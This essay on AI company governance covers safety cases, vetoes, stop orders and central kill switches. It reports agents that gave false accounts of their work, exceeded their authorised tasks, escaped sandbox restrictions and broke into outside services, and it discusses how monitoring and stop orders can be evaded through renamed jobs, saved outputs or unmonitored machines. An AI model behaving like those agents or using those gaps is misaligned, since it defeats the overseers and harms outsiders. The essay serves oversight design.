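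Review is less certain for the early stages than for a release. In the November document, OpenAI writes that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording allows some models to move from research to internal use without the group seeing them. That might be sensible for a minor update to a familiar model, provided someone outside the model's team decides what counts as minor.

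OpenAI can also lower the standard a model has to meet if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and satisfy itself that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The company reasons that its own restraint achieves less once the danger exists anyway. The drawback is that the least careful company then influences everyone's rules, much as the most optimistic unit does inside one organisation.

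### Three vetoes over training

Until the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's published rules covered deploying models more than training them. On 29 September the company proposed that a team should prepare a safety case before a frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI had begun to apply the proposals but expected to revise them.

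This is a stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group's advice. On the assumptions used earlier for Larkfield's units, one manager wrongly approves a harmful project (worth −1) 16% of the time. Three managers would all approve it only 0.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 3% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. But requiring all three to approve would also block a good project (worth +1) about 40% of the time with independent errors, and 32% of the time with correlated ones.

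Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the board and members of the technical staff should also have vetoes, so that the power does not rest with one level of management. He has a point, since three executives who want the same launch are unlikely to make independent errors, and engineers may know things about a run that senior managers don't. If every engineer had a veto, however, the most pessimistic one would decide, so the staff would probably need to choose a representative.

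The table combines the September guidelines with the older framework.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a frontier reinforcement learning run | The training team, with a safety case | Staff who put their doubts on record | Research head or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | The board, under its general powers |
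| Let employees use a model | The staff responsible for the model | The Safety Advisory Group, if the case reaches it | The chief executive or a delegate, if the framework covers the model | The board |
| Release a model | The staff responsible for the model | The Safety Advisory Group, and sometimes outside experts | The chief executive or a delegate | The board; its safety committee can delay the release |

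OpenAI also reorganised its Preparedness team in 2026. A reorganisation can weaken review if a duty belongs to a team that no longer exists, or if two teams each assume the other has it. The framework partly guards against this by giving the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board. But the advisory group still depends for its information on the people who run the tests and write the reports.

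### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where an accident can kill many people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

In a safety case, a team has to connect its test results to a conclusion. The team states what activity the case covers, what it is claiming about the risk, what evidence supports the claim and why that evidence is sufficient. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step. If the team hands over only test scores, the reviewer has to work out what they are supposed to prove.

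Suppose Larkfield's lead team wants to run its halted method once more, on a small model, to find out why the agent gave a false account of its work. A short safety case might look like this.

| Part | Larkfield's case |
|---|---|
| Scope | One small model; 500 test tasks; an isolated computer without customer data; four named researchers; approval ends after 30 days |
| Claim | The run will probably produce no false account that goes unnoticed, and an unnoticed one could do little harm |
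| Evidence about the agent | Staff checked 600 tasks recorded before the halt and found six false accounts |
| Evidence about the monitor | Staff planted 150 false accounts in old records, and the monitoring software flagged all of them |
| Known doubts | The agent's own false accounts may be subtler than the planted ones; further training may change the agent |
| Conditions for stopping | The monitor fails, the agent gains access to anything outside the isolated computer, or false accounts exceed 2% of tasks |

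Six false accounts in 600 tasks is a rate of 1%, but the team may have been lucky, so a cautious estimate is about 2%. The monitor missed none of the 150 planted accounts, but a monitor that misses 2% of false accounts would still pass that test about one time in twenty, so 2% is also a cautious estimate of its miss rate. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.04%, or four unnoticed false accounts in every 10,000 tasks. In a run of 500 tasks, the team should expect about 0.2 unnoticed false accounts.

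A reviewer would probably spend most time on the known doubts. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the agent's own false accounts as reliably as those the staff invented. Reinforcement learning makes this more doubtful, because if undetected false accounts earn a high score, training will produce more of them and the figures from the old records will no longer apply. The team could partly address this by pausing every 100 tasks to check a sample by hand.

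Now the product team asks to use the method. It has to submit its own case rather than rely on the lead team's approval, because it uses a different model, gives its agent access to customers' accounts and expects 50,000 tasks. Even if the same error rates applied, about 20 false accounts would go unnoticed, and customers would bear the consequences. The product team can reuse the test of the monitor if its records look similar, but it needs new evidence about its own agent. The lead team should comment on the application, since it knows what went wrong the first time, and the three managers with vetoes should decide.

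The lead team would also have to reapply if it wanted a larger model, more tasks or another 30 days. The approval covers only the stated activity, no matter who carries it out. People can easily forget this when the code already works and they sit near the team that got the approval.

A team can also benefit from the method without running it. The product team might pass on the faults of the lead team's agent by using it to write training examples or grade another model's answers. According to IT之家, one of OpenAI's September proposals is that the company should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including these two, and remove the effects if necessary. Larkfield's safety case should therefore specify in its scope how the agent's output may be used.

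The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can usually list the ways a part can fail, but Mowshowitz worries about relying on such lists for AI. He doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he still considers the guidelines far better than existing practice. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it. In Larkfield's case, that would mean recording every false account the agent attempts, including those the monitor catches.

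### Which experiments the rules reach

Larkfield's group of four has a small model, a modest computing allowance and no plan to release anything. Whether a company would ever review such a group's work depends on what triggers a review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It applies to an internal agent only if the agent is a substantial advance on what existed before. If OpenAI expects a model to pose a severe risk during development, it selects a version from partway through training for review. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. OpenAI defines a severe risk as a risk of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

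A small experiment with an existing model would normally fall outside these rules. The prototype behind most of the activity in July might have fallen outside them too. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, according to 日本時事新聞, and the company did not intend to release it. For the rules to apply, someone would have had to argue that the prototype was a substantial advance in some way other than size, or that it posed a severe risk before release.

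OpenAI's framework sets stricter rules for more dangerous models, using two thresholds called High and Critical. A model with High hacking ability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whatever the company plans to do with it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

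OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it decided that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later it was still planning the revision. A separate announcement on 1 September confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards OpenAI would require. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, written largely in 2023, out of date for systems that can hack on their own. The company's response to the danger included pauses in training, but it had to work out many of the requirements when the model already existed.

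A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident. It covers released models, but covers those in internal use only "in some cases". For internal use, the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Larkfield could use such a record to identify reasons to reopen a decision.

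Monitoring covers more than either framework. Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. By November it was monitoring all use of frontier models in research, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI therefore monitors many experiments that its senior reviewers may never have considered. But monitoring is meant to detect bad behaviour by a model, so it may not reveal that a well-behaved model is part of a project that somebody had ordered to stop.

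| OpenAI's rule | What brings an activity under it | What may escape |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | A planned release, a major advance in agents or a forecast of severe risk | Ordinary internal experiments |
| Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | External deployment, and some internal use | Most research before deployment |
| Safety cases for training (2026) | A frontier reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs; internal and external deployment |
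| Monitoring (2026) | Any research use of a frontier model | Work with less capable models |

Other leading companies also organised their rules around capable models. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of the companies' published policies, Anthropic would "develop an affirmative case" that it had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases could go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. At Google DeepMind, review started when a model reached an "alert threshold", which signalled that it was approaching a dangerous capability. One or more of the company's councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, then had to approve the response plan.

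In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended safety case review beyond public launches to some large-scale internal deployments. Microsoft's February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework began with tests of the company's most capable models and left the final decision on deployment to senior executives or their delegates. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026. None of the 2025 versions required every unit to get approval for every internal experiment.

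The companies can reasonably defend using a capability threshold to decide which models senior executives review. A large laboratory may run thousands of small experiments in a week, most of them harmless. If executives had to approve each one, they would soon stop reading the applications. The threshold lets them focus on the models that could do the most harm.

Review thresholds based on the model can miss work that breaks a stop order, because such orders often concern a method. Larkfield's lead team halted its training method because of its effect on an agent's honesty, and the method could have the same effect on a model well below any threshold. A company could close this gap without reviewing every project by keeping a short list of halted methods and requiring review whenever anyone wants to use one, at any scale. The list would take little work to maintain, and the group of four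 would know that their small project was not exempt.

### The Bing test in India

The best-known report of a test without the required approval appeared in The New York Times in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, and that this version contained an early GPT-4. A safety board run jointly by Microsoft and OpenAI was supposed to approve such releases, but he said it had not approved this one.

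Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had used an early version and that the board had not approved them beforehand. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told the company's directors about the matter. An employee mentioned it to one director as she was leaving a board meeting.

Microsoft's first denial may have been an honest mistake, since a spokesman might not know what a small engineering team did eighteen months earlier. But if the company could not easily find out which model it had shown to the public, it kept poor records. With a log of which model served which users, it could have checked in an afternoon.

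This case involved two companies, not one unit defying another within a single organisation. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and business partner, but no chief executive had authority over both companies' engineers. A joint board can bind a partner only as far as their agreement allows, and it relies on each side to submit the cases it should review. The companies could have added a technical block that stopped anyone from connecting a new model to Bing until the board had signed.

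The small size of the trial probably mattered too. Engineers often try out a feature on a small share of users before launching it, so they may have thought of the Indian trial as part of testing, even though it was a release for the people using Bing. A review rule that applies to "releases" needs to specify the minimum number of outside users that counts as a release, and the safest threshold is a single user.

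### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's review prevented the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

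OpenAI's decision involved a trade-off between persistence and caution. The new model was less "lazy", meaning that it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Customers want that persistence, but it may also lead an agent to continue when it should have asked for permission.

The cancelled launch is good evidence that a safety judgement can stop a product with a launch date, but weaker evidence that review would stop one when cancelling is very expensive. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI already had a strong model on sale. Mowshowitz praised the company for cancelling the launch and for being open about it, but thought it could easily skip a version. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A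 dishonest assistant annoys the people who pay for it, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. Those reasons would conflict more sharply over a model that pleased customers but endangered other people.

The decision also applied only to release. OpenAI hoped to continue reinforcement learning from the same base model and use it for later versions of GPT-6, Mowshowitz notes, quoting The Wall Street Journal. This is a sensible way to correct the faults, but it means work on the model continues after the company has stopped the launch. A company that does this needs a separate decision about what its researchers may do with the rejected model, and whoever makes that decision should see the same test results that led it to stop the launch.

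### Designs for a stronger review body

To close the gap in oversight between release and internal use, Stix and colleagues suggest two bodies in a 2025 paper for the safety organisation Apollo Research. An internal deployment team of technical staff would apply the company's safety policy to systems in internal use, monitor their behaviour and report problems. An oversight board with a wider range of expertise would decide which systems the company may use internally and on what conditions.

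Separating the team from the board has a practical advantage, because the team sees the systems every day and can notice when somebody gives an agent new permissions, while the board is removed enough from the work to refuse approval. At Larkfield, the team would be the obvious choice to keep the list of halted methods. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether it could look for internal systems itself or had to wait for other units to report them.

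*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, considers the more general problem of what such a board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should reach decisions and what resources it needs. The design choices that matter most for stop orders are whether the board is inside or outside the company and whether its decisions are binding or advisory.

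OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal body with an advisory role. Its members know the systems well and can get an answer from an engineer in minutes, but the chief executive can overrule or bypass them. An outside board with binding powers would be much harder for managers to pressure, but it would know less, meet less often and need access to secrets that the company would rather not share. Because the board could not give employees orders, a contract or the company's constitution would have to make its decisions binding.

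A company can mix these features. The Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board and can delay a release, but it does not manage the researchers. A workable division might leave routine approvals to inside advisers and send cases to a more independent body only when managers want to overrule the advisers or somebody wants to restart work that a stop order had ended. These cases should be few enough for the body's part-time members to read the papers properly.

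Another proposal is to model internal safety teams on independent government agencies. Lawmakers sometimes give an agency's head a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, so that the head can make unpopular decisions without being fired. Central banks have similar protections because politicians are tempted to keep interest rates too low before an election, and executives are under similar pressure before a launch.

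The comparison shows a weakness in OpenAI's design. Members of its advisory group serve for only one year, and the leadership chooses whether to reappoint them. Terms of three or four years, with the board making the appointments, would protect them better with little downside. The team would also need a budget that managers could not cut during a dispute. But a safety team that nobody can dismiss might be too cautious and block useful work, and its members will rarely be blamed for a discovery that never happened. The board would therefore need the power to overrule the team, giving its reasons in writing. At Larkfield, the product team could then appeal against a refusal, but it would have to persuade people who had also heard from the engineers who halted the method.

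## Making a stop order take effect across an AI company

A review body's refusal binds only the team that applied. To stop every other unit, someone with authority over all of them has to issue an order, and the people who run the machines have to be able to enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own work in 2026, but in several places the decision missed work it should have covered or took effect late.

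### A weak order and a strong one

On the afternoon of the test, the head of Larkfield's lead team might send research staff this message:

> Please stop using the long-task training method on the flagship model until we have sorted out the honesty problem. Safety testing can continue.

The order is not enough, because the product team also has the code. That team is training a smaller model, was not sent the order and doesn't answer to the head of research. The group of four can call its next experiment a safety test, perhaps sincerely. Nobody knows who will decide that the problem is "sorted out", so the first manager who feels reassured may restart the work. Loose exceptions and missing recipients allowed government programmes to continue in much the same way.

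A stronger order would come from the chief executive and go to every employee and contractor:

> From 3 p.m. today, nobody may train any model with the long-task method or with code derived from it, whatever the model's size or the project's name. Nobody may run a model already trained with the method, or use its output to train or grade another model. This applies to training, testing and everyday use, on our own machines, rented machines and machines a partner runs for us. The only exception is that four named researchers may run the small model described in safety case 14, for up to 500 tasks, within the next 30 days. By 4 p.m., stop any affected jobs still running. Team leaders must confirm by 5 p.m. that everyone in their team has read this order, and by Friday they must send the security team a list of their copies of the code and weights. Do not delete or move any copy. If you are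 unsure whether this order covers your work, stop and ask the head of safety, who will answer in writing within two working days. The head of safety and the chief scientist can lift the order for a named project if both agree. They need an explanation of the false account, test results for the model that the project will use, and written comments from the lead team. They will review the order on 1 March, but it stays in force until they lift it.

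The stronger order defines the work by what people do, not why they do it, so someone reading the computing records can check whether a job breaks it. The exception specifies a number of tasks and an end date for the same reason. Teams keep their copies because, if every team deleted its own, nobody could investigate the fault or confirm that the lists were complete. The security team can restrict access to the copies in the meantime.

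An order this broad is disruptive. If the product team has already trained its customer-service agent with the method, the team has to take the agent offline, and the client will complain. Larkfield might reasonably decide to keep that agent running under close monitoring. It should then write a second exception, with its own limits, instead of leaving the product team to work out what the order allows.

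### The missed chances before July

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had been acting outside their limits for weeks. One team saw warning signs in late May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Responders traced the activity to a particular test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

The agents' activity then caused an outage on 4 July. Staff made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had got round their restrictions again, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

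The responders on 27 June had an alarm and knew which test had caused it, so detection had worked. An engineer may still hesitate to interrupt another team's work, because the cost of a needless stop is obvious and the danger is hard to picture. By a rough calculation, the engineer should usually stop the test anyway. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports experts' estimates that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. If a needless stop would cost Larkfield $20,000 in idle machines and lost time, stopping would be worthwhile whenever the chance of preventing an incident was above 0.5% (20,000 ÷ 4,000,000), even if the only cost of an incident were an investigation at the lower figure. An engineer who is 95% sure that the alarm is harmless should therefore stop the test, and counting the harm to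 outsiders would make the case stronger.

OpenAI's new rules from August partly address this. For the most severe alerts, they expect responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders who are still unsure should therefore pause, whereas in June the test seems to have been allowed to continue because of uncertainty.

The restart on 7 July was a separate mistake. Repairs had removed the faults responders knew about, but the leaders of the response did not understand how the agents had been behaving. Anyone who lifts a stop order should first see every earlier warning about the same model or test, including warnings that went to other teams.

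### Clearing jobs one at a time

OpenAI's first order after the break-in halted inference for runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. The order was simple to apply because staff could tell whether a job was covered without asking about its purpose. Staff soon restored a more limited way of running code, then cleared workloads individually.

OpenAI put safety and alignment work first in the queue for clearance, which was better than exempting it, as Larkfield's weak order did. Safety researchers got their tools back sooner but still had to meet the new requirements, and other teams had nothing to gain by calling their work safety research.

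The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was narrower, covering only models intended for deployment. Other research and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. However, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had earlier withdrawn employees' access to a model built for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access once it had new tests, better monitoring and more control for users.

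By mid-August an OpenAI researcher had to keep track of several overlapping restrictions. One covered jobs with certain tools, another covered models intended for deployment, and a third covered a single large run. Astra, the model with possible Critical hacking ability, had stricter requirements. Each restriction may have been sensible, but a researcher could easily check one and forget another. A company in this position needs a single, current list of stopped work that every team can see.

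The new safeguards also gave teams a lasting reason to seek exemptions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, so a team with an exemption could do noticeably more with the same computing allowance.

### The failed stop of 20 September

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction and contacted an outside service. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a human reviewer acknowledged it roughly three minutes after that, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the failure of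 the automatic stop caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped at all.

If the alert was in the most severe category, the 30-minute rule should have ended the run about two hours sooner. The rule made people responsible for ending the run, but they expected an automatic system to do it, and some of them may have taken its failure to act as a sign that the run could continue. A stop order can prevent this misunderstanding by naming the person who has to act if the automatic system does not. At Larkfield, that could be whoever acknowledges the alert, who would then have five minutes to confirm that the run has ended.

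The run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the detection was of little use while the run continued. A safety case that relies on monitoring also needs evidence about what happens after an alert, such as the result of a timed drill in which staff stop a harmless job.

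OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. It would resume these only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (deliberately trying to defeat its own defences). It decided not to resume training the model involved, whatever the outcome.

The public descriptions of this pause did not quite match. OpenAI's report limited the ban on inference to work with tools, "defined broadly". But Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, as writing that "all inference for our most capable models" remained stopped. The company's statement in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* mentioned only training, which would resume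 once OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards. Staff may well have had a precise order, but the public statements did not make clear whether a researcher was allowed to ask the model a question without giving it any tools.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that frontier training and internal inference resumed on 1 October. The second condition had proved important because OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If OpenAI had required staff only to fix the original gap, it could have restarted with the other weaknesses still in place.

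OpenAI also restarted on the condition that it would train frontier models without internet access until it judged its safeguards adequate. Partly lifting an order in this way is often better than choosing between a complete ban and a return to normal, but somebody then has to check compliance with the remaining restriction for as long as it lasts.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic defined several of its stops by training environment. A training environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and the rules for scoring its attempts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the spring the company's teams were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others had faults that nobody had noticed.

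In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It asked the teams that owned the environments to test and repair them, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before being used in another training run. During the freeze, reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

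An order attached to an environment still applies when a team switches to another model, which would have closed the gap in Larkfield's weak order. The team that wants to use the environment also has to show that it is sound. However, the certification depends on the reviewers' judgment. Anthropic found that some reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long. It has been tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

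The same spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards. This left fewer people available to continue the projects on hold. Each team could return to its old job once it met set criteria, rather than on a fixed date, and most had done so by early summer.

But this effort largely missed tests, especially those that outside organisations ran for Anthropic, and three of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in such tests. OpenAI had a similar gap, since its monitoring before July had concentrated on internal use and large training runs. Both companies may have overlooked testing as a risky activity because they thought of it as part of the solution.

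After the July incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and kept higher-risk training environments out of use for several weeks. It could not give orders to the outside organisations' staff, but it could withhold its models until those organisations agreed to new safety practices. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports.

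| Stop in 2026 | What it covered | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to production training environments | New certification for each repaired environment |
| OpenAI, July and August | Frontier inference with risky tools; some reinforcement learning | Clearance of each workload; more evidence of alignment before the largest run |
| Anthropic, July and August | Hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments | New safety practices for testers; monitoring or manual review of environments |
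| OpenAI, September | All training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed; further red-teaming |
| Anthropic, October | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Evidence that safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

Apart from the April freeze, the companies wrote these conditions after something had gone wrong. Anthropic had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted them to be predictable and verifiable instead of "ad-hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Adler was talking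 about the whole industry, but his point also applies within one company. OpenAI says it expects to pause again, so it could write most of the next order now, agree who will sign it and practise carrying it out.

### Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that grants and withdraws permission for research jobs. When a researcher starts a job, the job must be registered and given its own identification number. If it uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case. Each time the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room denies the job permission to use any model.

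The job's own code may keep running after that, but it gets nothing more from the models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that OpenAI put the check outside that code because research teams write their own programs and change them often, and the company did not want to rely on each team to build a stop that worked. The external check also means that a central order takes effect even if the team concerned disagrees with it or is asleep.

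A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay arises because the system stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. The service would make almost no difference if staff spent two and a half hours deciding whether to give the instruction, as they did in September. It helps more when a monitoring system can order the stop itself, which OpenAI now allows in some cases. CIOL notes that the company has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

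If Control Room fails, all requests that depend on it are refused until it works again. This means nobody has to decide during a failure whether work may continue, and no team can gain time by disrupting the service. However, a fault could halt harmless research across the company, and frustrated teams may then ask for a way to bypass the system. OpenAI applied the rule to frontier research first and expected to extend it to the rest within days.

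Similarly, Anthropic plans to move its internal agents onto centralised infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts internet access for internal AI agent tests*.

### What a central switch cannot settle

If Larkfield had had a service like Control Room on the day of the halt, someone could have stopped the product team's job in under a minute. But the stop would have applied only to that job, not the training method, so the team could have registered a new job using the same method under another name the next morning. To prevent this, whoever approves registrations would need the list of halted methods and would have to ask whether each new job used one. The same person should check any job whose owner says it involves no agents, since that answer removes the need for a safety case.

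Cutting off a model's output ends reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt tasks before its attempts can be scored, but it does not stop work that needs no new output. A team can still refine a model on finished examples. If the group of four had saved records of the old agent's work, it could probably train a small model on them without making a request that the service would refuse. It could also copy weights and improve the code for later use without such a request. A stop order can forbid all of this, but the company would have to enforce it by other means, such as controlling who gets computing time and who can open the files.

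The service also reaches only the machines connected to it. OpenAI continuously checks for software that serves models without Control Room's permission, which is a sensible precaution on its own network. But these checks are unlikely to find a copy of Larkfield's code on a contractor's computer or a model running on machines rented with a company card. A stop also doesn't remove copies that already exist. The security team would at least know where to look for them if the lists it receives from team leaders are complete and honestly reported.

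Many people in the company should be able to use the switch to stop a job, because the first person to see a problem may be junior. If they needed a senior manager's approval, an alert at night could go unanswered until morning. A few people might abuse the power or stop jobs too readily out of caution, but the company can deal with that by recording each stop and reviewing the reasons.

Far fewer people should be able to restart a job than to stop one. If the owner of a stopped job can restart it, the stop is only a request to reconsider. At Larkfield, the head of safety and the chief scientist would both have to approve a restart, and the system would block the job until each had recorded a decision and the evidence for it. Neither could then restart the work by privately asking an engineer, and anyone who later wondered why the method was running again could look up who had allowed it.

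## Detecting unapproved work through records and internal audit

If Larkfield's group of four carries on under another project's name, its jobs will appear in a register like Control Room's, but nothing about them will look obviously wrong. Somebody has to notice the work in the records, understand what those records mean, and have the authority to keep asking questions.

### The traces a project leaves

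Research uses people, materials and money, and an organisation normally keeps some record of each. It keeps most of these records for other purposes, such as paying salaries or finding software faults, so investigators seldom find the answers they need in them.

| Trace | What it can show | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Budget codes | Who is paying for a group of people | What those people do all day |
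| Staff assignments | That people who know a halted method still work together | That they are using it |
| Code changes | Who edited which files, and when | That anyone ran the code |
| Computing use | Whose account used how many chips, and for how long | What the job was for, unless somebody reads its code |
| Purchases | Rented machines, data or outside help | Anything done with equipment the company already owns |
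| Access logs | Who opened or copied weights | What they did with the copy |

Records are more convincing together. Suppose one of the four opened the old weights on a Tuesday, a job started on Wednesday under the borrowed project name, and that project ran out of computing time a week early. Each of these has an innocent explanation, but it is unlikely that all three are innocent. The investigator could then read the job's code, which would probably settle the matter.

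The absence of a record is weak evidence that nothing happened, unless the investigator knows that the records are complete. The CIA's vault had no log, so there was no entry for the shellfish toxin. A clean job history is also weak evidence if the team can delete its own entries.

### Google's Dragonfly

Dragonfly was Google's code name for a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. It is an unusually well documented case of employees trying to find out from internal records whether colleagues had really stopped working on a project, although nobody had halted this one as a danger to public safety. Most of the public account comes from The Intercept, a news site that relied mainly on anonymous sources and got few answers from Google.

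Google's legal, privacy and security teams have to review every new product. In January 2017 the privacy review of Dragonfly went to Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at the company. According to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*, Scott Beaumont, who ran Google's business in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that when Beaumont heard what the reviewers planned to examine, he replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions." Three other people who worked on the project supported Zunger's account of how Beaumont treated the reviewers.

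The six to eight privacy and security staff carried on anyway. Their report warned that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to work as part of their system of policing and surveillance. Zunger planned to present it to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in late June 2017, and nobody told Zunger or the security team.

The project's leaders also kept few written records. Two sources said that executives often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 staff knew about the project, and managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to anyone else. It stayed secret for more than 18 months, until The Intercept reported on it in August 2018.

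Google's chief executive backed Dragonfly and the company's privacy team knew that it existed, so the programme as a whole was not quite covert in the sense used here. But the team did not know about one important part of it. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory that passed its visitors' searches on to Baidu, China's leading search engine. The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018) reports that Dragonfly engineers obtained large sets of these searches and used them to work out which results the new service would have to block. Google's rules required privacy staff to review any such analysis, but they learnt of this one from the press.

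The privacy team confronted the executives in charge, who then barred the engineers from using the data. The engineers instead used Chinese-language searches from countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were a poor guide to what people in China search for. Work stalled, and Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects. The reviewers succeeded in stopping Dragonfly once they could show that it needed specific data it had no permission to use, after their arguments about the whole product had failed.

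In mid-December 2018, Google executive Caesar Sengupta told the remaining Dragonfly staff that there were "no plans to launch" and that Google was moving them to new cost centres, the budget codes to which it charges salaries. They were to finish their current work first. The Intercept reported in early 2019 that some employees outside the project doubted this and began monitoring the code for Dragonfly's two phone apps. They counted about 500 changes in December and more than 400 in January and February combined. About 100 workers were still in Dragonfly's cost centre.

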